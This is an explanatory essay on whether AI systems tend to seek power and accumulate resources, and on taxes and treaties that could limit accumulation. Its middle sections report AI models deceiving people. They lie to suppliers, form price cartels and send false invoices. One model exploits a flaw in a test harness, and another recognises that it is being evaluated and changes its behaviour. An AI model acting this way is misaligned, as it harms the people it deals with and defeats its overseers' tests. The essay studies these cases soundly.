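Alex Turner and his colleagues formalized part of this argument in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They studied agents that move between a finite number of states, each of which gives some reward. For example, suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a hub, from which it can reach any one of three other final states. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four final states. In 18 of them, the state with the highest reward is one the agent reaches through the hub, so an agent that cares only about where it ends up should usually avoid shutting down.

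The theorem extends this to any environment where one choice leads to a larger set of similar options than another. Turner and his colleagues define an agent's power in a state as, roughly, how well it could do from there on average across many possible goals. If each reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the agent can expect 3/4 at the hub, where it can choose the best of three rewards, and 1/2 if it shuts down.

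The result assumes that the agent always makes the best possible choice and that its environment has this kind of symmetry. It also doesn't show that seeking power is always best. An appendix proves that one action can bring more power than another without being the best choice for more goals, because gaining power can be a detour from the goal.

The main criticism is that the theorem counts all possible goals, while companies try to train particular ones. If training reliably produced AIs that were willing to shut down, it wouldn't matter that 18 out of 24 arbitrary goals favoured the hub. The theorem is also about options rather than wealth. An agent that can already reach every outcome it might want gains no new options from another billion dollars.

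*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), by Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, drops the assumption that agents choose perfectly and covers any decision-maker that people could aim at many different outcomes by changing its settings. If an agent in the earlier example picks at random among the final states that are good enough, and every state is equally likely to qualify, it still enters the hub three times out of four. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the result to trained AIs "insofar as" they optimise the reward they were trained on. Nobody knows to what extent they do, since training can reward a behaviour without making the reward the AI's goal.

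### The billionaire and the sunlight

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, an essay by Yudkowsky that his research institute, MIRI, republished from Twitter, argues that having plenty would not make an AI share. It responds to optimists who expect superintelligent AIs to leave people alone because the solar system has room for everyone. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap so that light still reached Earth would reduce its energy by about 0.000000045%. The same share of the $170 billion owned by Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury-goods company LVMH, is $77, and the essay's point is that Arnault won't give someone $77 just because he wouldn't miss it.

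People could buy the sunlight instead only if they could pay an AI more than the light was worth to it. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but Yudkowsky replies that this assumes both sides will go on existing whatever they earn. After cars arrived, many horses could no longer earn the cost of their hay, and their owners sent them to glue factories.

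One objection is that billionaires do give money away. The 400 richest Americans have given away just under 5% of their wealth, about a hundred million times the share that Earth would need. Yudkowsky says he is claiming only that people don't give up even tiny sums for goals they have no interest in, not that Arnault never does any good. If Arnault spent his fortune on random $77 projects, he could pay for fewer than three billion of them and would almost certainly miss any particular one.

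But by the earlier formula for giving, an AI would spare Earth's sunlight if it gave people's welfare only about half a billionth of the weight it gave its other goals. Yudkowsky accepts that an AI that cared about people could easily keep them alive. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 gigawatts for everyone, which is roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. In *ASIs will not leave just a little sunlight for Earth*, the essay's discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critical reader in turn agreed that AIs that didn't care about people wouldn't spare the light.

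The price could also be higher than $77. If the collectors couldn't move out of the way as Earth travelled round the Sun, the AI would have to leave a gap along the whole orbit. It would then give up about 0.004% of its energy, equivalent to $7 million of Arnault's fortune, which is still a small share. A more serious problem is that the AI would have to care about the people alive now. An AI that valued happy minds in general might prefer to use Earth's sunlight to run many more simulated ones.

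Yudkowsky's argument is therefore sound for AIs that are completely indifferent to people, but it doesn't show that AIs will be indifferent. Companies train their models on human writing and reward them for being considerate, so slight concern for people seems quite possible. Researchers can't yet check whether this concern would persist in a much more capable system.

The argument also depends on there being at least one AI that wants all the sunlight. Yudkowsky expects companies to create one because they will keep replacing AIs that want little. If OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, he writes, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. He also describes a security test in which OpenAI's model o1-preview had to break into a program, but the program had failed to start. The model found a flaw in the testing system, started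 a new copy of the program and made it print the secret text the model was looking for. The model was persisting at a task OpenAI had set. Such persistence would help an AI accumulate resources, but it doesn't show that the AI wants them.

### Selection among AI agents

Markets could favour AIs that accumulate even if companies didn't set out to build them. Suppose 1,000 AI-run firms start with $1 million each and earn 20% a year. Their designers meant them all to pay out their profits, but a mistake in one firm's instructions makes it reinvest everything. After 38 years that firm owns more than the other 999 combined. This could happen even if the firm's AI wanted only to follow its instructions.

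Selection could work more reliably on AIs than on human savers and their heirs, because a firm can copy an AI manager exactly and keep the copies running as long as it can pay for them.

AIs with other goals could often keep up by copying their rivals' strategy. An AI that wants to build parks can reinvest everything for a century and then build them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano called the idea that this always works the "strategy-stealing assumption". The assumption fails for an AI that has to keep people fed and safe this year, because it must spend money that its rival can reinvest. An AI that refuses to lie will also lose some deals to one that is willing to. And an AI that wants to enjoy its resources can't copy a rival that is willing to use them all up to grow slightly faster.

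In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) applied this reasoning to hypothetical space colonists who settle around a star, build new ships and send them on to more distant stars. If nobody can enforce property rights over unclaimed stars, the colonists at the frontier will eventually be those whose way of life lets them sustain the highest average speed, whatever most colonists would have preferred.

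For example, suppose stars are 10 light-years apart and ships travel at half the speed of light. Colonists who stay five years at each star advance at 40% of the speed of light on average, and colonists who stay a century advance at about 8%. If both groups spread out in all directions for the same length of time, the faster group reaches more than a hundred times as much volume. But the slower colonists could keep the stars they already had if those stars were easy to defend.

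This kind of growth also slows down. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* points out that colonists can't multiply exponentially forever, because each of them takes up space. If they spread outward at a constant speed, the volume they have reached grows with the cube of time. It becomes eight times as large between year 1,000 and year 2,000, but grows by only 0.3% in the thousand years after year one million.

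Selection isn't inevitable either. Hanson (2008) wrote in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that our descendants' behaviour will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial period. The genes in one body work together, for example, but different animals and tribes mostly compete. Two AIs that dislike waste could agree to expand more slowly, but an AI that values expansion for its own sake would gain nothing from the agreement.

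### What AIs do when told to make money

The best-known test of how well AI runs a business is a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI safety company Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a year to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints. The instructions tell it to maximise its bank balance, which is its only score. The table combines the results with the models' conduct, as Andon Labs reported it in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Some of the conduct comes from a version in which models run competing machines.

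| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six competitive games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected collusion about 30 times, but lied to suppliers |

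Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or had clearly made the number up on purpose. The most successful model never lied, so making more money didn't require dishonesty. However, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better than earlier versions but earned less.

Some models also sought control as a way to make money, as Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for stock so that it could dictate his prices.

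None of these models came close to the highest possible profit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, four times what GPT-6 Astra made.

Models have done much worse with real money. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and after 77 hours all 15 had lost money. Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Astra spent only $65 per business on advertising. Claude's businesses made 11 sales but lost an average of $203.

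Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar experiment, in which seven models each received $300 and a computer and were told to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Nearly all the models chose to sleep most of the time, and one, Muse, slept for over 40 hours in a row. A person with an insatiable desire for money would probably have spent more of that time working.

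These experiments measure how well models make money and what they will do to get it. They can't show whether a model wants money, because the experimenters told it to get as much as possible, and a model with no wants would also keep accumulating if it followed that instruction. Better evidence would come from giving models money and no goal, or from telling them $5,000 is enough and watching what they do after they reach it.

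Models may also behave differently if they know they are being tested. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the vending machine simulation and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that customer complaints and a supplier's bankruptcy were part of the test, placed only small orders and finished twelfth. A model that suspects a test might also hide a desire to accumulate more.

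### Do models stop at a target?

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) came closer to testing whether models stop when they have enough. It gave Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini simple 100-step tasks and ran each task ten times per model. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity near a target, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. At each step it could add to the quantity or do nothing, and the quantity also moved up or down at random. The model gained a point for each unit it added but lost ten for every unit of deviation once the quantity was more than ten units from the target.

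Both models usually managed this. But when they had to keep two separate quantities near their targets, they often started well and then increased one far past its target. By the end of one run, GPT-4o mini was adding 325 units at a time, and the quantity was almost 11,000 above its target of 100. Each of those additions earned 325 points and came with a penalty of about 110,000.

Another task rewarded models for building up two totals, with diminishing returns to each and a penalty for letting them become unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first total from the eleventh step on, so it reached 1,076 while the second stayed at 154. A hint about the need for balance improved the results but didn't prevent every failure.

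Greed is a poor explanation, since the models were losing points. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start copying its own recent answers, so that a few increases in a row lead to more, and that models may fall back on maximising when they are uncertain. An AI that keeps buying computers out of habit would still take as many as one that wants them. The study set out to describe kinds of failure rather than to measure how common each one is, and both models date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's.

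### Designing an AI that has enough

Designers could give an AI a goal it can complete and let it stop once it is sure enough of success. The AI with the seeds could stop as soon as their chance of survival reached 99%. Economists call this "satisficing", or accepting any result that is good enough. But it also permits excessive plans, because building a thousand seed banks would meet the 99% standard too. Yudkowsky adds that an AI designed to limit its effort might find it easiest to build another AI without that limit to do the job. Designers could make the AI choose the good-enough plan with the fewest downsides, but then they would have to count every downside that matters, including harm to other people.

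Pihlakas and Kuriakose favour goals that work like regulating body temperature, where too much is as bad as too little. An AI with such a goal has no reason to push the quantity beyond its target. It could still have reason to acquire more resources to hold the quantity steady, as a greenhouse owner might buy one backup heater after another. For money and other means to an end, they recommend diminishing returns, so that each additional unit adds less value than the last. They expect that training models this way would help them balance several goals. But if the returns are logarithmic, another doubling always adds some value.

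Having many goals doesn't prevent unlimited accumulation either. If training gives an AI a hundred goals and 99 can be fully satisfied, the AI will satisfy those and then spend everything else it can get on the last one. Yudkowsky thinks training will probably produce at least one open-ended goal, because a goal without limits on space, time or effort is simpler than one with them. That is plausible for goals that arise by accident, but developers can also reward an AI for staying within limits. Nobody knows how well this would work in systems more capable than people.

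A third approach is to limit the task. A company could ask an AI to design a bridge by Friday using at most $1,000 of computing power, and then end the session. If the data centre enforces the budget and the deadline, the AI doesn't have to feel satisfied in order to stop. The limits fail if the AI can get around them, for example by hiring another AI that has no budget. The owner can also run the AI again as soon as it finishes, so an AI that stops after earning $10,000 will earn $10 million over a thousand runs.

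## What rules could limit accumulation?

A rule that works against one cause of endless accumulation may do nothing about another. If some fortunes grow faster than others year after year, a yearly tax can close the gap. If a few people have unlimited wants, a government can limit how much they own, though no law can change what they want. If companies or states accumulate because they fear each other, they have to accept limits together, because a limit on only one would weaken it against the others.

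### Taxing the gap in growth rates

In the earlier selection example, accumulators start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 9% a year while everyone else's grows by 5%. A yearly tax of 3.7% on the accumulators' wealth would remove their advantage, because 1.09 × 0.963 is just under 1.05. The table shows how long they would take to own half of all wealth under different taxes, leaving aside what the government does with the revenue.

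| Tax on accumulators' wealth | Years to own half (9% against 5%) | Years to own half (28.5% against 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 123 | 41 |
| 5%, once | 124 | 42 |
| 2% a year | 267 | 51 |
| 3.7% a year | Never | 63 |
| 10.6% a year | Never | Never |

A one-time tax shrinks a fortune but doesn't change how fast it grows, so the owner soon makes back the money. A yearly tax has to match the gap in growth rates, so it has to rise if AI widens that gap.

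Trammell and Patel recommend a high tax on capital, with rates that rise with wealth. The rising rates matter because if everyone pays 2% a year, accumulators' wealth still grows faster than other people's by the same ratio. A government can't identify accumulators in advance, but it can tax large fortunes at higher rates, and anyone who keeps accumulating will eventually have one.

Economists like a flat tax on consumption, with the revenue shared equally, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later, so it doesn't discourage saving. But it takes little from a fortune that is mostly unspent. With a 25% tax, someone who has $10 billion and spends $50 million a year including tax pays $10 million, or 0.1% of her wealth. If she doesn't raise her spending, her fortune grows as fast as before. Someone with $1 million who spends $60,000 pays $12,000, or 1.2%. The equal payments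 would help people with little money, but in Trammell's analysis a few people still eventually own all the capital. Preventing that requires a tax whose total future cost is a larger share of wealth for richer people.

A consumption tax with rising rates would come closer. But the rich could put off spending until a friendlier government lowered the rates, and in the meantime they would still own the machines and have the power that comes with them.

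### Inheritances and compulsory spending

Trammell and Patel would tax large inheritances especially heavily and add money to small ones, perhaps starting with a payment to every newborn. They think this would be less of a deterrent to saving than taxing the living, because people usually care less about their heirs' money than about their own. They cite an estimate that about half of what people leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. In Carroll's model of wealth as a luxury, a large tax on bequests hardly changes the richest people's behaviour.

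An inheritance tax slows a fortune's growth less when its owners live longer. A 40% tax every 30 years has about the same effect as a yearly wealth tax of 1.7%. If owners live long enough to pass on their wealth only once a century, the equivalent yearly rate falls to about 0.5%, and if they never die, they never pay the tax.

Another option is to require rich people to spend a minimum share of their wealth each year, as American foundations already must. Suppose accumulators earn 9.5% a year on their wealth and spend 0.5% of it. If the law made them spend 4.5%, their wealth would grow by 5% a year instead of 9%, the same rate as everyone else's. Trammell and Patel point out that if the state confiscates whatever people fail to spend, the rule amounts to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level, though politicians wouldn't have to call it a tax. The minimum would also need to rise with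 returns, because a foundation that earns 30% and spends the required 5% still grows by 25% a year.

Owners could get around the rule by spending on things that resemble investments, such as research. And a billionaire who has to spend $4 billion a year may build yachts and rockets she wouldn't otherwise want. The rule would then limit her share of wealth while increasing her use of steel, energy and labour.

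### What these taxes would cost

Today, growth in rich countries depends mainly on better technology, so a fall in saving makes a country poorer than it would have been but doesn't slow its growth permanently. Under full automation, growth would depend on how much of their income capital owners reinvest. Suppose they earn 30% a year on their capital and reinvest four-fifths of it, so the economy grows by 24% a year. If the government taxes that capital at 5% a year and the people who receive the money spend it all, growth falls to 19%. After 20 years, the economy is 32 times its original size instead of 74 times. Most people would still be better off with the tax if they would otherwise get no share of the economy.

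High taxes would also be easier to justify if machines did all the work, because governments would no longer need to let people keep much of what they earn to encourage them to work hard.

The harder problem is that owners can invest elsewhere. Suppose an investor has $100 in each of two countries, and one of them raises its tax. She leaves her machines where they are and invests all her profits in the other country. At a 5% return, it takes more than eight years for her capital in the low-tax country to reach twice her capital in the high-tax one. At a 100% return, it takes about seven months. Trammell and Patel add that robot factories wouldn't need local workers, so they could be built anywhere, perhaps even in international waters or space.

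Large countries can pressure tax havens today because the havens' economies are small. In 2010 the United States threatened to take 30% of payments to foreign banks that didn't report their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. But if growth depends on capital, the country that attracts the most capital could outgrow all the others combined, and they could no longer threaten it. Land is easier to tax because it can't move abroad, but taxes on land and other natural resources can't raise more than those resources earn, which is about 5% of the world's income.

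Governments have cooperated on taxes with some success. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of large multinational companies. If a company pays less than that in one country, others can collect the difference, so a tax haven gains little by charging less. The United States later won an exemption from the main rules for its own multinationals, which shows how easily a powerful country can weaken such an agreement.

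### France's minimum tax

The economist Gabriel Zucman proposed that French residents with more than €100 million pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year. Someone with €1 billion who already paid €5 million in other taxes would owe another €15 million. Zucman expects the tax to raise €15–20 billion a year, according to ThePrint.

Eva Sas, who sponsored the bill, told a parliamentary committee that the 500 largest French fortunes had grown from €124 billion to €1,170 billion in 20 years (Assemblée nationale (2025)). That is about 12% a year, though part of the growth comes from new people joining the list. A 2% tax would have raised money and reduced the growth to a little under 10% a year, but the largest fortunes would still have grown faster than other people's wealth.

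The National Assembly passed the bill on 20 February 2025 by 116 votes to 39, with most deputies absent or abstaining. The Senate rejected it in June by 188 to 129 (China Daily, 2025). Left-wing parties tried to add the tax to the budget that October, but the Assembly voted it down by 228 to 172 (The Express Tribune, *French lawmakers reject wealth tax as budget tensions mount*, 2025). Both chambers rejected the tax again in autumn 2026, the Assembly on 16 October (Boursorama, *Budget : l'Assemblée rejette la taxe Zucman sur les "ultrariches"*, 2026) and the Senate in November (Jacquot, *Budget 2027 : le Sénat écarte à nouveau la taxe Zucman*, 2026).

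The government's main objection in 2025 was that France had never taxed business assets, according to Bloomberg's *French Lawmakers Reject Wealth Tax Proposals for Budget* (2025). A founder with €1 billion of shares in a company that pays no dividends would have to sell some of them to pay the tax. If she started with 25% of the company and sold 2% of her shares every year, she would own about 17% after 20 years. People who want to limit private power would see that as an advantage, but a founder who cares more about control than money would fight the tax hard.

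The Assembly also rejected the Socialists' lighter version, which exempted innovative and family-owned companies. Many of France's greatest fortunes are stakes in family companies, so the exemption would have left much of that wealth untaxed. Deputies did back a weaker tax on assets that rich people keep in holding companies.

### California's billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the worldwide wealth of every billionaire who lived in California on 1 January 2026, mostly to pay for health care. The health workers' union SEIU-UHW led the campaign for it. Voters rejected it in November by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026).

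On the same day, they narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets and can be undone only by another popular vote (ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026)). Billionaires had put $159 million behind it (Yu, Hwang and Kuang's *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (2026)). The attempt to tax billionaires therefore left California with less power to tax wealth than before.

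Opponents of Proposition 40 outspent its supporters by more than ten to one. *California's Proposition 40 fell victim to the Billionaires Paradox* (Croucher, 2026) reports that Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave more than $100 million to the opposition and bought a $42 million house just across the border in Nevada. Someone who faces a $10 billion tax bill comes out ahead on average if a $100 million donation lowers the chance of the tax passing by more than one percentage point. A nurse who would benefit from better-funded hospitals has no comparable reason to give.

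Money was only one reason the measure failed. Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union, both usually allies of the left, argued that a one-time tax wouldn't fix the state's finances. In June the union behind the tax offered to cut the rate to 2%, but Newsom's office still considered the proposal flawed. Not every billionaire opposed it. Lin (2026) reports in *Billionaires fleeing California could turn a $30 billion tax windfall* that Nvidia's Jensen Huang took the opposite side from Brin.

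Voters were more willing to tax high incomes. Californians made a higher income tax on top earners permanent, Washington's voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's voters adopted higher rates for the rich. These taxes do little to slow the growth of the largest fortunes, because they don't apply to gains on shares the owner hasn't sold.

### Did the billionaires leave?

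Some billionaires left before anyone had voted on the tax. Google co-founder Larry Page started cutting his ties with California in 2025 and spent $173 million on houses in Miami. The move could save him nearly $15 billion if the tax passed (Lake, 2026, *Larry Page could dodge nearly $15 billion in taxes after leaving California*).

*The Net Present Value of the California Billionaire Tax Act* (Jaros and Rauh, 2026) found that publicly confirmed departures had already removed 28.6% of the wealth the state could have taxed. The economists who designed the tax had assumed people would avoid only about 10% of it, and expected it to raise roughly $100 billion. Jaros and Rauh expected about $30 billion, partly because they also allowed for defeats in court. California's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst predicted tens of billions.

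Jaros and Rauh then subtracted the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay, and concluded that the state would lose $38.9 billion overall. That figure is much less certain than the count of departures. The tax's designers replied that the calculation assumes losses that won't last. The estimate also depends on how heavily future losses are discounted. Losing $1.4 billion a year forever is equivalent to losing $70 billion now at a discount rate of 2%, but $28 billion at 5%.

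Many of these losses had probably already happened by election day. The union filed its proposal more than two months before the date that decided who would pay, so the people with the most at stake had time to leave. Someone who had moved to Florida in 2025 wouldn't start paying California income tax again just because voters rejected the measure. The calculation is therefore a better guide to whether the union should have proposed the tax than to how people should have voted.

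The tax would also have done little to limit compounding. Croucher cites an estimate that the fortunes of California's billionaires grew by 144% between 2023 and 2025. At that pace, they would have regained what a 5% tax took in about six weeks.

### Giving everyone a share

A government could also let capital keep growing and make everyone an owner. Under "universal basic capital", each person would receive shares and the income from them. On Patel's podcast, Imas said he finds this safer than a monthly payment from the state, because shareholders have property rights, while people who can't earn wages and depend on a government cheque are at the mercy of whoever is in power. But shares take years to pay off. A negative income tax, which tops up low incomes, would help as soon as it became law, though a later government could abolish it.

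Imas's main worry is that nobody knows which companies' shares to give people. Patel asked what would happen if the government handed out shares in Anthropic but an unknown robotics company ended up with all the profits. Buying shares in many companies would help, but small investors and governments can't easily buy into the private companies where much of AI's growth happens.

Trammell suggested deciding what to tax separately from what to give people. A government could raise money through a broad consumption tax, use it to buy shares and distribute them. He thought this would be better than seizing part of a single well-known company.

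People who receive shares can sell them. After Russia gave its citizens vouchers for state companies in the 1990s, many sold theirs cheaply, and a few businessmen ended up with the best companies. A sovereign wealth fund avoids this by keeping the shares and paying out only part of the returns. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, usually between about $1,000 and $2,000 in recent years. But the politicians who control such a fund can change the payments, which is the danger Imas wanted to avoid.

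*The Windfall Clause* (2020), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes a different solution to Imas's problem. AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits if those profits ever became enormous, so nobody would need to guess which company would win. In one illustrative schedule, a company pays nothing on profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. At today's world output, a company that made $2.3 trillion in profit in a year would owe about $240 billion.

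A company gives up little by signing today, because it will probably never earn that much, so the promise is easier to get. But the eventual winner would have an enormous reason to break it and the money to fight in court. OpenAI has already dropped a cap on its investors' returns. The clause also fails if the winner never signed. A law covering every large AI company would be more reliable, but it would face the same problem of companies moving abroad.

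### A ceiling on personal wealth

The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns argues in *Limitarianism* (2024) that nobody should be extremely rich. For a country like the Netherlands, with good public services, she suggests that governments should aim for a society in which nobody has more than about €10 million. She argues, among other things, that great wealth lets people buy political influence, which undermines democracy, and that money beyond what people need to live very well does little for them and could meet others' urgent needs.

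The limit would leave most people with as much as they said they wanted in the survey of 33 countries. But it would drastically reduce the wealth of the rich. If each of the 3,302 billionaires in UBS's count kept $10 million, together they would have $33 billion instead of $19.7 trillion.

Critics object that someone who has reached the ceiling has no financial reason to start another company or invest carefully. A tax of 100% above the limit would also raise less money than a lower rate, because people would stop earning what the state would take. The lost revenue is a serious problem if the aim is to pay for people's needs, but less so if the aim is to protect democracy, since the limit would be useful even if it raised nothing. Full automation would weaken both objections, because the economy would depend less on anyone's effort.

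The democratic argument has a different weakness. A limit on wealth wouldn't end the power of founders who hold special voting shares, as Anthropic's do, unless those shares were limited too. The shares that rich people gave up would also need new owners. If nobody could hold more than €10 million, most large companies would belong to the state, to funds or to millions of small shareholders, and the people who ran those funds could become very powerful.

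### Limits that bind rivals

None of these rules removes the fear that drives rivals to keep accumulating. In Hirshleifer's model, an agreement to arm less benefits both sides, but either can gain even more by secretly breaking it. Each side therefore needs to know that the other has accepted the same limit and is keeping to it.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 met both conditions. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the missiles being destroyed and were stationed permanently outside a missile factory in each country. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

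The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned an entire class of weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. A laboratory that makes weapons can look much like one that makes vaccines, so cheating was far easier to hide than with missiles.

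Inspectors could count AI chips and measure the electricity that data centres use, but a company could keep a better training method secret, much as the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons laboratories. OpenAI's proposed capability limits would therefore need checks on training methods as well as chips.

Even the missile treaty lasted only while it covered the rivals that mattered. The United States withdrew in 2019, after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. American officials also complained that China, which had never signed, could build as many of these missiles as it liked.
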